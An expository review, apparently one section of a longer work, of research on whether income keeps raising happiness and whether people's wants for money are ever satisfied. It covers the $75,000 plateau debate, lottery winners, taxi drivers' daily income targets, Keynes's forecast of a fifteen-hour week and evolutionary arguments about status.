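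The evidence on wellbeing supports the same conclusion. Wellbeing was fairly strongly linked to status in face-to-face groups in the 2012 studies, but it is only weakly linked to income compared with the rest of the country. Anderson and colleagues also cite Clark (2003), which found that unemployment hurt people more when those around them had work. They suggest that being the only person without a job means a particularly large loss of status, though it may also be harder to blame the economy when everyone else is employed.

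If people want money partly for respect, its value depends on whom they meet, because income brings status only from people who earn less. A lawyer who moves to a richer suburb may find her new neighbours less impressed by her income than her old ones were. She might earn more of their respect by coaching the local swimming team than by making another £50,000 a year.

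## Income and wellbeing at high incomes

Psychologists and economists have argued since 2010 about whether Americans reach an income beyond which more money no longer makes them feel better. They distinguish emotional wellbeing, which is how good or bad a person's days feel, from life evaluation, which is how a person rates their life when they think about it. For example, the mother of a newborn may be tired and tearful most days and still rate her life very highly.

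### A plateau at $75,000

Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup poll of 1,000 Americans a day in 2008 and 2009. Gallup asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had experienced certain feelings during a lot of the previous day. Kahneman and Deaton gave each person one score for happiness, enjoyment and smiling, and another for freedom from worry and sadness.

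Kahneman and Deaton found that life evaluation rose steadily with the logarithm of income, but emotional wellbeing rose only up to about $75,000 a year. Health, loneliness and caring for someone predicted daily feelings better than income did, and a low income made misfortunes such as divorce and illness more painful.

The famous $75,000 figure was the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000. Households earning more than $120,000 scored about the same as those earning $90,000 to $120,000, so the plateau began somewhere at or below $90,000. One interpretation was that money beyond this level is only a measure of how people compare with others, so they go on wanting more after it has stopped improving their days.

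### Reports by smartphone

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, measured feelings as they happened by prompting participants on their phones at random moments with the question "How do you feel right now?" They answered on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. He collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults and found no plateau. Happiness rose with the logarithm of income at almost the same rate up to $80,000 (a slope of 0.109) as above it (0.110). Life satisfaction also kept rising.

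Killingsworth suspected that earlier studies found a plateau because they asked yes-or-no questions. In those studies, over 70 per cent of responses from even the poorest people were already at the highest possible level of positive feeling. Someone who said yes to feeling happy on $60,000 could not report feeling happier on $160,000. On Killingsworth's continuous scale, only 5.5 per cent of responses were at the top.

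His participants were not a representative sample, but their life satisfaction rose with income in the same way as it does in the representative samples he cites from *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013). Most of the link between income and happiness remained after he controlled for age, gender, marriage and education.

*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* describes research that found no relationship between income and daily happiness in the American Time Use Survey, and a German study that replicated the result. According to Killingsworth, richer people in the American research were less sad but no happier. In his own data, richer people had more of every positive feeling he measured and less of every negative one.

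### The joint reanalysis

Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Deaton did not take part. They suspected that the plateau existed only among unhappy people, and looked for it in Killingsworth's data (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). They ranked the people in each income band by happiness, then compared people at the same percentile in different bands. A person at the 15th percentile, for example, is happier than 15 per cent of the people in her band. The slopes in the table show how steeply happiness rises with the logarithm of income.

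| Place in the ranking | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5th percentile | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th percentile | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people, happiness rises quickly with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. That figure is close to the old threshold after adjusting for inflation. Around the middle of the happiness ranking, happiness rises with income at a steady rate, and at the 85th percentile it rises faster above $100,000 than below.

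Kahneman and Deaton found a real pattern, but their questions could not show how far it applied. At high incomes the average score for positive feelings was 89 per cent of the maximum, so a typical question separated only the least happy 11 per cent from everybody else. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a memory test so easy that most healthy people get full marks, which can measure the severity of dementia but cannot rank healthy people. Killingsworth missed the pattern because he looked only at averages, in which the flattening among the least happy people and the steepening among the happiest partly cancelled out.

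Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that above $100,000 the remaining miseries are ones that money does not relieve, such as bereavement and clinical depression. This is plausible, but the study compared different people at the 15th percentile of happiness at each income, rather than following unhappy people as they became richer. The estimated slope of 0.34 is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.67 either way, so the true slope could be as high as 1.0, roughly half its value at lower incomes. There is strong evidence that this group's happiness rises more slowly above $100,000, but weaker evidence that it stops rising.

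### What a logarithmic relation means

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of income is associated with the same rise in happiness, so the rise between $50,000 and $100,000 equals the rise between $500,000 and $1 million. An extra dollar is therefore associated with one-twentieth as large a rise at $1 million as at $50,000.

In Killingsworth's data, median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Income doubles slightly more than four times over that range, so each doubling is associated with an increase of about 1.2 points, which is the figure used in the table.

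| Income | Gain from an extra $10,000 | Gain from an extra 10% | Extra income needed for one more point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25,000 | 0.58 | 0.17 | about $20,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.32 | 0.17 | about $39,000 |
| $200,000 | 0.08 | 0.17 | about $156,000 |
| $1 million | 0.02 | 0.17 | about $780,000 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since only 1.2 per cent of Killingsworth's participants had household incomes above $500,000.

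For most people, a given percentage rise in income goes with about the same gain in happiness at high incomes as at low ones, but an extra dollar goes with a smaller gain. Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, read the joint reanalysis as showing that the marginal utility of income, the benefit of a little more of it, is no lower at high incomes than at low ones. This is true only of percentage rises. For a dollar to matter as much at $200,000 as at $50,000, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income would have to be four times as steep at the higher income, and for most people it was about the same. Killingsworth himself says that a dollar matters less the more a person earns. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why income inequality in America is hurting collective happiness*, his results imply that a given sum spent on pay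 rises would produce 100 times as much happiness among people on $40,000 as among people on $4 million.

The relation may not be exactly logarithmic everywhere. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* reports a worldwide analysis of life evaluation in which a given percentage rise in income had the greatest effect at about $665 a year, near the World Bank's poverty line. Above that, the effect shrank but stayed positive. "Indefinitely" is too strong, because no survey can show what happens beyond the highest incomes in it.

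### How much income matters

The relationship between income and happiness is weak. The correlation in Killingsworth's data is 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance in happiness between people. It accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance in life satisfaction, where the correlation is 0.17.

Other circumstances have small effects too. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a roughly fourfold difference in income had about as large an effect on daily feelings as a weekend or being a caregiver, twice the effect of being married, and less than a third of the effect of a headache. If feelings kept rising with the logarithm of income, offsetting a headache would take more than three fourfold increases, or over 64 times the income. But a headache is usually gone by the next day, while a higher income can improve every day a little.

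People vary widely around these averages. Killingsworth asked participants how important money was to them. Happiness rose more than four times as steeply with income among those who considered money relatively important (a slope of 0.149) as among those who considered it relatively unimportant (0.035). Low earners were happier if they thought money unimportant, and high earners were happier if they thought it important. People who equated money with success were less happy on average, whatever their income.

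A sense of control over life could statistically account for 74 per cent of the link between income and happiness, and trouble paying bills for 38 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the two factors overlap. Neither figure proves a cause, since being happy may make people feel in control, but they suggest that income does more than pay for treats. Someone with savings can leave a bad landlord or replace a broken boiler the same day. ScienceBlog describes research by Klein Teeselink and Zauberman which found that ill health and unemployment do less harm to the wellbeing of people with high incomes.

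### People with millions

*Money and Happiness: Extended Evidence Against Satiation* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared 33,269 Americans on a wide range of incomes with two groups of rich people whom earlier researchers had surveyed. One group was 49 people from the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans, and the other was 2,129 millionaires from around the world. The paper is self-published and not peer reviewed. CBS News reported that the very rich people in the study had a net worth of between $3 million and $7.9 million.

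According to Knowledge at Wharton, low earners rated their life satisfaction at just above 4 out of 7 on average, and the wealthiest groups at close to 6. That difference is about 58 per cent of the gap between the low earners' score and the maximum. The gap between the wealthiest groups and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

This threefold gap could arise simply because wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that each tripling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Suppose low earners have $25,000 a year, middle earners have $75,000, and rich people have 27 times as much as middle earners, or about $2 million. Middle earners are then one tripling above low earners, and rich people are three triplings above middle earners, so the second gap in wellbeing is three times the first. The result therefore does not mean that a dollar matters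 more to the rich.

The comparison also adds little to the original dispute. The rich groups rated their lives but did not report their moment-to-moment feelings, and Kahneman and Deaton had already found that life evaluation kept rising with income. Killingsworth thinks it plausible that the feelings of the rich also keep improving, because people who are more satisfied with their lives usually feel better too. But the correlation between the two in his earlier data was 0.61, so they could still differ considerably among the very rich. The groups also came from different countries and decades, and Killingsworth doubts that money alone would produce such a large difference for most people.

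### Happiness at work

Knowledge at Wharton's *More money makes people happier but not at work* describes a paper Killingsworth published in November 2025, in which he analyzed more than 1.8 million observations of nearly 30,000 employed Americans. Outside work, happiness rose steadily with income. During working hours, it stayed flat or fell slightly for most people. The exception was the roughly 3 per cent who earned between $200,000 and $600,000. They were the happiest at work, though still less happy there than elsewhere.

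Killingsworth offers two explanations. One is that people cannot spend money to make a boss kinder or a dull task disappear. The other is that better-paid jobs may bring stress and responsibility that cancel out their advantages. Income from other household members supports the second explanation. A teacher married to a banker gets some of the benefits of the banker's salary without the stress of the banker's job, and income of this kind was associated with greater happiness both at work and outside it.

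Higher earners also tend to work longer hours, which can cancel the gain in happiness from a higher income. Suppose a woman is awake for 112 hours a week and works for 40 of them, and her happiness is 60 at work and 70 the rest of the time. Her average is 66.4. A promotion raises her happiness outside work to 72, which brings her average to 67.7 if her hours stay the same. If she has to work 50 hours, her average is only 66.6, and at 55 hours it falls to 66.1, so she would have been happier without the promotion. In the data, higher earners are still happier on average, so longer hours do not usually cancel the whole gain.

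### Limits of the answer scales

Reported happiness cannot keep rising with the logarithm of income indefinitely, because survey scales have a maximum score. This hardly affects Killingsworth's data on feelings. Someone who scores 70 out of 100 on an income of $100,000 and gains 1.2 points with each doubling would need 25 doublings to reach 100, or an income of more than $3 trillion a year. The limit is much closer on the seven-point scale of life satisfaction, where rich people already average nearly 6. If billionaires scored no higher than millionaires on that scale, its upper limit might be the reason.

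Researchers also cannot assume that a rise from 50 to 60 on a happiness scale is the same improvement as a rise from 80 to 90. If everyone uses the scale the same way, uneven steps change how fast happiness seems to rise with income, but not whether it rises. A median score that is higher in a richer band stays higher however the steps are spaced.

The problem is more serious if people on different incomes use the scale differently. A woman used to long holidays and good restaurants may expect more of an evening before she calls it "very good". Her scores could then stay at 70 while her evenings improve, and the plateau would hide a real gain. The error could also go the other way if, as Boyce and colleagues allowed, high earners overrate their happiness. Killingsworth asked about income and feelings on different occasions, which makes such overrating less likely in his data but does not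 rule it out.

Better scales also seem to matter in comparisons over time. *Economic development and emotional well-being* used several questions with graded answers across 33 European countries. It found that emotional wellbeing was higher in richer countries and rose within countries as national income grew, and it suggests that cruder measures may partly explain why earlier researchers found only a weak link. This bears on the Easterlin paradox, though the study does not claim that growth caused the improvement.

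### Lottery prizes and cash grants

None of these surveys shows that income makes people happier, since temperament or illness could affect both income and happiness. Lotteries give better evidence because they award money at random.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. The 3,362 respondents had won about $277 million in total. The researchers compared only people who had the same chances of winning. In one lottery, for example, they matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets in that month's draw but did not win a large prize. The survey invitation did not mention lotteries.

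| Measure | Effect of $100,000 after tax, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 |
| Happiness | 0.016 |
| Mental health | 0.013 |

The first two effects are statistically significant and the last two are not. The effect on life satisfaction is about 0.07 points per $100,000 on the survey's 0-to-10 scale. It showed no sign of fading over the years, which counts against the idea that people soon get used to being richer. Most of it seems to come from winners being more content with their finances.

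Lindqvist and colleagues also converted the prizes into yearly incomes, so they could compare the effect of winning with the differences in wellbeing between rich and poor Swedes. The effect on life satisfaction was about as large as those differences would predict, but the effect on happiness and mental health was about a third of the predicted size. This supports part of Kahneman and Deaton's view, that money improves how people judge their lives more than how they feel. It also suggests that much of the link between income and feelings in surveys may not be caused by income, although the estimates for feelings are too imprecise to be sure.

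Changing the spacing of the scale did not easily overturn the result for life satisfaction. To reduce the effect to zero, Lindqvist and colleagues had to assume that the gap between the unhappiest people and those at the 1st percentile was over 100 times as large as the gap between the 10th percentile and almost the top.

The study provides little evidence about high incomes. The players' median household income was about $47,000 a year after tax. Even a $400,000 prize raised a typical household's expected income over the rest of the player's life by only about 29 per cent. To test whether the effect disappears at high incomes, researchers would need to give similar prizes to people who are already rich.

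Cash grants have mostly gone to people with incomes far below the disputed plateau in wellbeing. Lindqvist and colleagues cite experiments in which unconditional grants improved wellbeing in the short run in Kenya and Malawi, but not in Ecuador. These experiments help to show that money can raise wellbeing, but not whether it still does at high incomes.

### From wellbeing to wanting

Killingsworth thinks the wealthy keep pursuing more money partly because it brings them steady gains in happiness. If those gains diminished, he told Knowledge at Wharton, we would expect wealthy people eventually to stop.

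Under the logarithmic relation, someone who lives on an hourly wage and works 10 per cent longer can expect 0.17 more points of happiness, whether she earns $20 an hour or $200. But if half her income comes from investments, the same extra work raises her total income by only 5 per cent, which goes with about 0.08 points. As her savings grow, the gain from extra work keeps shrinking, while losing an evening reduces her happiness as much as before. If she cares only about her own happiness, she will eventually stop working for more money, even though having more would still make her slightly happier.

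People could satisfy their desire for income even if their wellbeing kept rising slowly as they earned more. A plateau in wellbeing would not show that they had stopped wanting more income, either. Among the least happy people in Killingsworth's data, happiness hardly rises with income beyond $100,000, but he did not find out whether they had stopped wanting more money.

His question about the importance of money comes closest to measuring this. Higher earners considered money slightly more important than lower earners did, with a correlation of 0.12, so there is no sign that people care less about money as they earn more. But this may be because people who care about money choose better-paid work. Someone could also consider money extremely important without wanting more of it, such as a retired banker who remembers being without it.

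## When people stop earning and accumulating

To find out whether people ever have enough money, researchers have also asked them how much they want and studied when they stop working for it.

### How much money people say they want

*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) describes a survey of about 8,000 people in 33 countries. Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked each person to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and then choose a prize in an imaginary lottery. The prizes rose tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Every prize had the same odds and required no work, so a person with unlimited wants should have chosen the largest.

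Only a minority did so in any country. Quartz reports that the share was 39 per cent in Indonesia and 32 per cent in the United States, but only 8 per cent in China and Russia. According to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022), most people in 86 per cent of the countries wanted $10 million or less. In India and Russia, most wanted no more than $1 million.

These answers had no consequences for the people who gave them, and a modest one may make a better impression. People were also putting a price on a way of life, so choosing $10 million did not mean they would turn down another million. They may also be wrong about their own limits, because their targets may rise as they get richer. Others may have avoided the top prize because they didn't want the fame and bodyguards that would come with it.

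Choosing the top prize doesn't prove that a person's own wants are unlimited. People who chose it were more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they did not rank helping others higher among their values. Someone could want $100 billion to eradicate malaria without wanting anything more for herself.

The survey is fairly good evidence that most people do not think they want endless money. But the limits they named are so high that few will reach them. Someone who saves $10,000 a year would need 1,000 years to save $10 million, ignoring interest. Over an ordinary working life, a person who wants $10 million and a person who wants an infinite amount may behave the same way.

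Scarcity, as economists use the word, would exist even if people's wants were limited. If each of 8 billion people wanted $10 million, the total would be $80,000 trillion, which is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Bath Spa University points out that the richest person's fortune of over $200 billion could give more than 200,000 people their ideal lives. That allows $1 million per person, and at $10 million per person the fortune would be enough for about 20,000 people.

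Easterlin used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that as incomes rose, people went on wanting about two more of the goods than they had. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalyzed the full data on 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer such wants.

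This result is less impressive than it sounds because it depends on a list of ten goods. Someone who owns all ten cannot report wanting an eleventh, so rich people will tend to have fewer unfulfilled wants on any short list. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, replies that nobody objected to the list when Easterlin used it. He also reports that only about half of the people surveyed wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. These broader questions avoid this problem, though someone who already has a lot of money could still answer that she wants it.

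### Taxi drivers and daily targets

New York taxi drivers usually lease a cab for a twelve-hour shift, keep the fares and go home when they like, so their hours show when they decide they have earned enough for the day. *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) found that drivers tended to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, as they would if they stopped once they reached a daily earnings target.

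Stopping work each day at a fixed income target is an inefficient way to earn money. Suppose a driver makes $24 an hour one day and $40 an hour the next. If he stops each day at $240, he works 10 hours and then 6, earning $480 in 16 hours. He could earn the same amount in 15 hours by working 7.5 hours on both days, and he would do better still by working longer on the $40 day.

In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) models drivers who value a dollar more below their income target than above it. In the table, a driver with a target of $300 values each dollar at $1.20 until he reaches it and at $0.80 afterwards. A driver without a target values every dollar at $1. Both tire as the day goes on, so after h hours, another hour of driving is as unpleasant as losing $3h.

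| Earnings per hour | Hours without a target | Hours with a target | Day's earnings with a target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $24 | 8.0 | 9.6 | $230 |
| $28 | 9.3 | 10.7 | $300 |
| $30 | 10.0 | 10.0 | $300 |
| $32 | 10.7 | 9.4 | $300 |
| $36 | 12.0 | 9.6 | $346 |

When hourly earnings are close to $30, the driver with a $300 target works fewer hours as hourly earnings rise. On a very bad day he stops before reaching the target, and on a very good day he keeps working past it. Money above the target is worth less to him but still worth having, so even in this model the target is not a satiation point.

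Economists summarize this behaviour with an elasticity, the percentage change in hours that goes with a 1 per cent rise in hourly earnings. A driver who always stops work after earning the same amount has an elasticity of −1. Camerer and colleagues' estimates ranged from about −0.9 to −1.3 in their two larger samples, but were close to zero in the smallest, which covered 70 shifts by 13 drivers.

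Farber had far more data, because New York now requires taxis to record every trip electronically. He analyzed just over 5 million shifts by 8,802 drivers between 2009 and 2013 and estimated an elasticity of +0.59. Drivers worked longer on good days, especially on night shifts, when they have more freedom to choose their stopping time.

The result depends on how Farber measured a good day. Hourly earnings are the day's income divided by hours, so if a record overstates a driver's hours, it also understates his hourly earnings, and he seems to have worked long hours for low pay. Farber got an elasticity of −0.10 when he used each driver's own hourly earnings, and the +0.59 when he instead used other drivers' earnings on the same day. Camerer and colleagues made a similar correction, but with much less data. Neither correction deals with days when many drivers want to stay home, which could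 cause a shortage of taxis and raise the earnings of those who go out.

Drivers may also base their targets on what they expect to earn. A driver who knows that Fridays are busy would then set a higher target for Fridays, and only unexpectedly high earnings would make him go home early. Farber calculated that about seven-eighths of the variation in hourly earnings was predictable. For the half of days on which earnings were closest to what drivers could have expected, the target model predicts an elasticity near −1, but Farber found +0.38.

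Farber found that taxi drivers' hourly earnings were no higher in the rain, because heavier traffic cancelled out the benefit of having more passengers. This contradicts the target model's explanation for why it is hard to find a taxi in the rain, which was that drivers earn more, so they reach their targets and go home sooner. About 7 per cent fewer taxis were on the road when it rained, probably because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

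Some drivers do seem to stop early on good days. Farber found negative elasticities for about a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers. Drivers who started with low elasticities were more likely to quit driving, and those who stayed learned to work longer on good days. Camerer and colleagues had also found the most negative elasticities among inexperienced drivers, so stopping at a target may be partly a beginner's mistake.

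### Targets that change during the day

In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), Farber found that a driver's income target, if he had one, varied a great deal from day to day, and that most shifts ended before he reached it. In *New York City Cabdrivers’ Labor Supply Revisited* (2011), Crawford and Meng used the same data but gave each driver targets for both hours and income, based on his previous shifts. They concluded that this model fit the data.

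Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, used 5.8 million shifts from 2013 to study how the timing of drivers' earnings affects when they stop work. After eight and a half hours, a driver is about 3 per cent more likely to stop if they have earned 10 per cent more that day. The increase is about 10 per cent if the extra money came in the last hour, but there is little or no effect if it came in the first four.

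Thakral and Tô explain this with an earnings target that adjusts when a driver earns more or less than expected. They estimate that it adjusts for about 40 per cent of a surprise within an hour and about 90 per cent within four. If a driver unexpectedly earns an extra $50, he feels about $30 ahead an hour later, $18 ahead after two hours and $6 ahead after four. An airport trip at breakfast time would therefore hardly affect when he goes home, but the same trip in the late afternoon might lead him to stop.

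Bessone and Pugliese (2021), in *Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?*, show that the same pattern can arise when nobody has a target. Suppose a group has 100 tired workers and 100 energetic ones. After an hour of low pay, all the tired workers go home, and 10 per cent of the energetic ones leave in the next hour. After an hour of high pay, everyone stays. If half the tired workers and 10 per cent of the energetic ones then leave in the next hour, that is 30 per cent of the group. High pay only delayed the departure of people who were already tired, but the higher quitting rate makes it look as if high pay caused them to leave.

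Bessone and Pugliese tested this with 452 data-entry workers in Chennai, India, whose pay per item switched at random between a high and a low rate during the day. The usual method suggested that workers stopped sooner after earning more, particularly if they had earned it recently. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared only workers who had just chosen to continue at the low rate, and who were therefore unlikely to be tired. This comparison assumes that a worker's energy stays much the same throughout a shift. It also cannot detect the effect of pay in the period just before the decision, when Thakral and Tô would expect the strongest response.

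Experiments with unexpected cash give little support to the idea that people simply work until they reach a daily earnings target. In *Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply*, Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2025) had a Westerner visit an Indian market one morning and pay betel-nut sellers 500 rupees for a pack that usually cost 17. The sellers received about a week's earnings, but they stayed as long as other sellers that day and haggled just as hard. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the money may have come early enough for the sellers' targets to adjust.

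Bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya behaved as if only money they had earned counted toward the day's cash target. *The Daily Grind* (Dupas, Robinson and Saavedra, 2020) reports that they worked more on days when they needed cash, and became suddenly more likely to stop once they had earned what they needed. Yet random cash payouts, worth about a day's earnings on average, did not change how much they worked. If the drivers had wanted only a certain amount of cash, they should have worked less after a payout. They may instead have used the target to make themselves keep pedalling.

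Recent earnings probably affect when some taxi drivers stop for the day, but a fixed daily target no longer looks like a good description of drivers in general. This weakens one of Juechems and Summerfield's main examples of a learned set point for money. Even a fixed daily target would let total earnings keep growing, so a driver who stopped at $240 every shift would earn $2.4 million over 40 years at 250 shifts a year.

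### What lottery winners do about work

A large windfall is a better test of whether people want a limited income over their lives. If a woman earns $50,000 a year and wants no more, then wins a prize worth $10,000 a year, she should cut her earnings by $10,000.

*Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, 2001) surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s. It found that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced earnings by about 11 cents, and by more among people aged 55 to 65.

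*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found a similarly modest response among Swedish lottery winners. Their earnings fell at once and stayed lower, by similar amounts across sex, age and education. The researchers' model implies that each dollar of unearned income reduces lifetime earnings by 17 cents for a winner aged 20 and by 4 cents for one aged 60, who has fewer working years left to cut back.

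*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger response among American lottery winners. For each extra dollar of unearned income, winners earned about 50 cents less and paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings, which left them with 60 cents more to spend. Higher-income households cut their earnings by more, so high earners were not unusually reluctant to give up paid work.

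The three estimates are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different assumptions to convert prizes into yearly income and because taxes and working conditions differ between the countries. But all three lie between the two extremes. On average, winners used part of the money to buy free time and part to buy other things, so most still wanted more of what money could buy.

An average can hide people who have reached that point. If half the American winners had cut their earnings dollar for dollar and the other half hadn't cut theirs at all, the average cut would still be 50 cents. Many jobs don't allow small reductions in hours, so a winner who wants slightly more free time may have to keep her old hours or resign. People who buy lottery tickets may also want money more than most people do.

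### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes predicted in 1930 that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and that people might then work fifteen hours a week. He was about right on living standards in Britain and the United States. But according to the OECD, American workers still average about 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week averaged over all 52 weeks. German workers average about 1,340, or 26 a week, partly because many work part-time.

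Higher pay, unlike a lottery prize, raises the income people give up for each hour of leisure. They may therefore keep working long hours even if their wants haven't grown with their incomes, although growing wants are the simplest explanation for Keynes's error. Suppose a worker values her income at its logarithm and finds every hour of work equally unpleasant. If she works h hours at a wage of w, her income is wh, and an extra hour adds about w/(wh) = 1/h to her utility. The wage cancels out, so she works the same hours at £40 an hour as at £5. By contrast, someone who wanted only a fixed income would cut her week from 40 hours to 5 if her hourly pay rose from £5 to £40.

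This worker has no satiation point, but she would keep working even without growing wants or jealous neighbours. As her wage rises and she gets richer, each extra pound becomes less valuable to her, by exactly enough to offset the higher wage. She would work less if she won a lottery, because the prize would make her richer without raising the value of her time.

People may want shorter working weeks but be unable to get them, because training and insuring two part-time workers can cost an employer more than doing so for one full-time worker. Average living standards overstate the gains of many workers, because incomes have grown faster at the top. Some necessities, such as a house within reach of a good job, have become very expensive. Competition for positional goods can also keep everyone working without making anyone better off. Other people like their jobs or their coworkers' company.

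Part of the leisure Keynes expected has come as retirement rather than as a shorter working week. In 1930 more than half of American men over 65 were still in the labour force, compared with about a quarter now. A man might work 40 hours a week until 62, then stop earning and spend the next twenty years at leisure.

Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans. Insatiable wants alone can't easily explain this gap, because Germans seem unlikely to be born wanting less. Differences in taxes, unions, holidays and part-time work probably matter more.

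### Greedy people and very rich people

*Dispositional Greed* (Seuntjens, Zeelenberg and colleagues, 2015) defines greed as always wanting more and never being satisfied with what one has, and measures it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "One can never have too much money". People with high scores tended to be more envious and less satisfied with their lives.

Some evidence suggests that greed scores predict behaviour. In *When Enough Is Not Enough* (2020), Zeelenberg and colleagues found that greedier people were more prone to the overearning that Hsee and colleagues had demonstrated with chocolates. But a high greed score does not explain why a person never feels she has enough, because the score is more or less her own report of that feeling. The feeling could come from childhood poverty, rivalry with a brother or enjoyment of the pursuit itself.

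In Bain and Bongiorno's international survey, people with unlimited wants were more likely to be young and live in cities, and they placed more value on success, power and independence. Gender, education and socioeconomic status made no meaningful difference. Unlimited wants were more common in countries that accept inequality and put the group before the individual, although China was an exception. These differences make it unlikely that wanting money without limit is a fixed part of human nature, though age and culture may affect what people admit to wanting as well as what they want.

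Billionaires who keep working are the most familiar examples of people who never have enough, but they are few, and they became billionaires partly because they did not stop. Suppose 1,000 founders each own a business worth $10 million, and 800 of them sell and retire. Anyone who later builds a $1 billion business will come from the remaining 200. A journalist who interviews only billionaires might conclude that success never satisfies anyone, although 800 of the founders were satisfied with what they had.

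The same selection affects lists of high earners. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), Smith, Yagan and colleagues found that many of the highest-earning Americans own businesses that depend on their own work. When an owner retires or dies early, profits fall by about three-quarters. So a dentist who owns a chain of clinics and stops working because she has enough will tend to drop out of the top income group soon afterward.

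A growing fortune is also poor evidence that its owner wants more. At a return of 5 per cent, $1 billion earns $50 million a year, and the owner would have to spend or give away about $137,000 a day to stop it growing. A billionaire who has lost interest in money could still get richer every year. How she uses her time is better evidence, but even if she goes to the office every day, she may be there for the work, the power or the respect of her rivals.

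## Evolved and learned origins of open-ended wants

An animal that eats too much becomes slow and heavy, and one that overheats may die within hours. Animals that stop eating or move into the shade in time leave more descendants, so natural selection favours set points for food and heat. It may not favour a point at which a man has had enough rank. If a man's chances of raising children keep improving as he rises from the bottom of his group to the top, one who loses interest halfway up will leave fewer descendants than one who keeps trying.

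Competing for rank also takes time and can cause injuries, so selection should favour people who give up when a contest is no longer worth it. When that happens depends on their rivals and allies, who vary from group to group, so someone who judges each contest separately will do better than someone born with a fixed target. On this argument, we should therefore expect many people to stop seeking higher rank, but we have no reason to expect that any particular level of respect will satisfy them.

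A weaker argument may be enough for money. Our distant ancestors never owned a thousand times what they could use, so their feelings about owning still more could not have affected how many children they had. The desire for money might lack a satiation point simply because the conditions that would have selected for one never arose.

This account does not assume that people seek food or rank to have children. Robson and Robalino (2025) explain in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* why inherited wants for such things work better than a want for children alone. Suppose option A brings two children with probability two-thirds and one child otherwise, while option B brings two with probability one-third and one otherwise. A woman who tries each option once and picks whichever brought more children, tossing a coin if they tie, will settle on B a third of the time. She will then have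 1.56 children on average, compared with 1.67 for a woman born preferring A. If nothing else changes, the second woman's line will be about twice as large as the first's after ten generations. An inherited desire for respect could likewise reflect the experience of many ancestors, which nobody could gather in one lifetime.

### Rank and reproduction in small-scale societies

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 associations from 46 studies. It counted strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as measures of status, and outcomes such as the number of wives or surviving children as measures of reproductive success. The average correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19. It was similar among foragers (0.18), gardeners (0.17) and farmers with ploughs (0.18). It was higher among herders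 (0.29), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The result for foragers suggests that rank helped men to reproduce before anyone farmed, if modern foragers are a fair guide to ancient ones. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in men's reproductive success, but even a small advantage can spread a heritable trait over many generations. Among other primates, the correlation between male rank and mating success was 0.80. If males desired rank only as strongly as it helped them reproduce, men would care about it much less than male monkeys do.

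Von Rueden and Jaeggi looked for straight-line relationships, so their average correlation doesn't show whether the last steps up the hierarchy bring as many extra children as the first ones. They suggest that where children depend on inherited property, men may have fewer children in order to invest in status, although those at the very top may not face this choice. The correlation between status and number of surviving children was about 0.30 in societies where men could have several wives and 0.19 in societies where they could not. A limit of one wife probably makes the benefit of higher status level off sooner, which weakens the argument against a stopping point in the desire for status.

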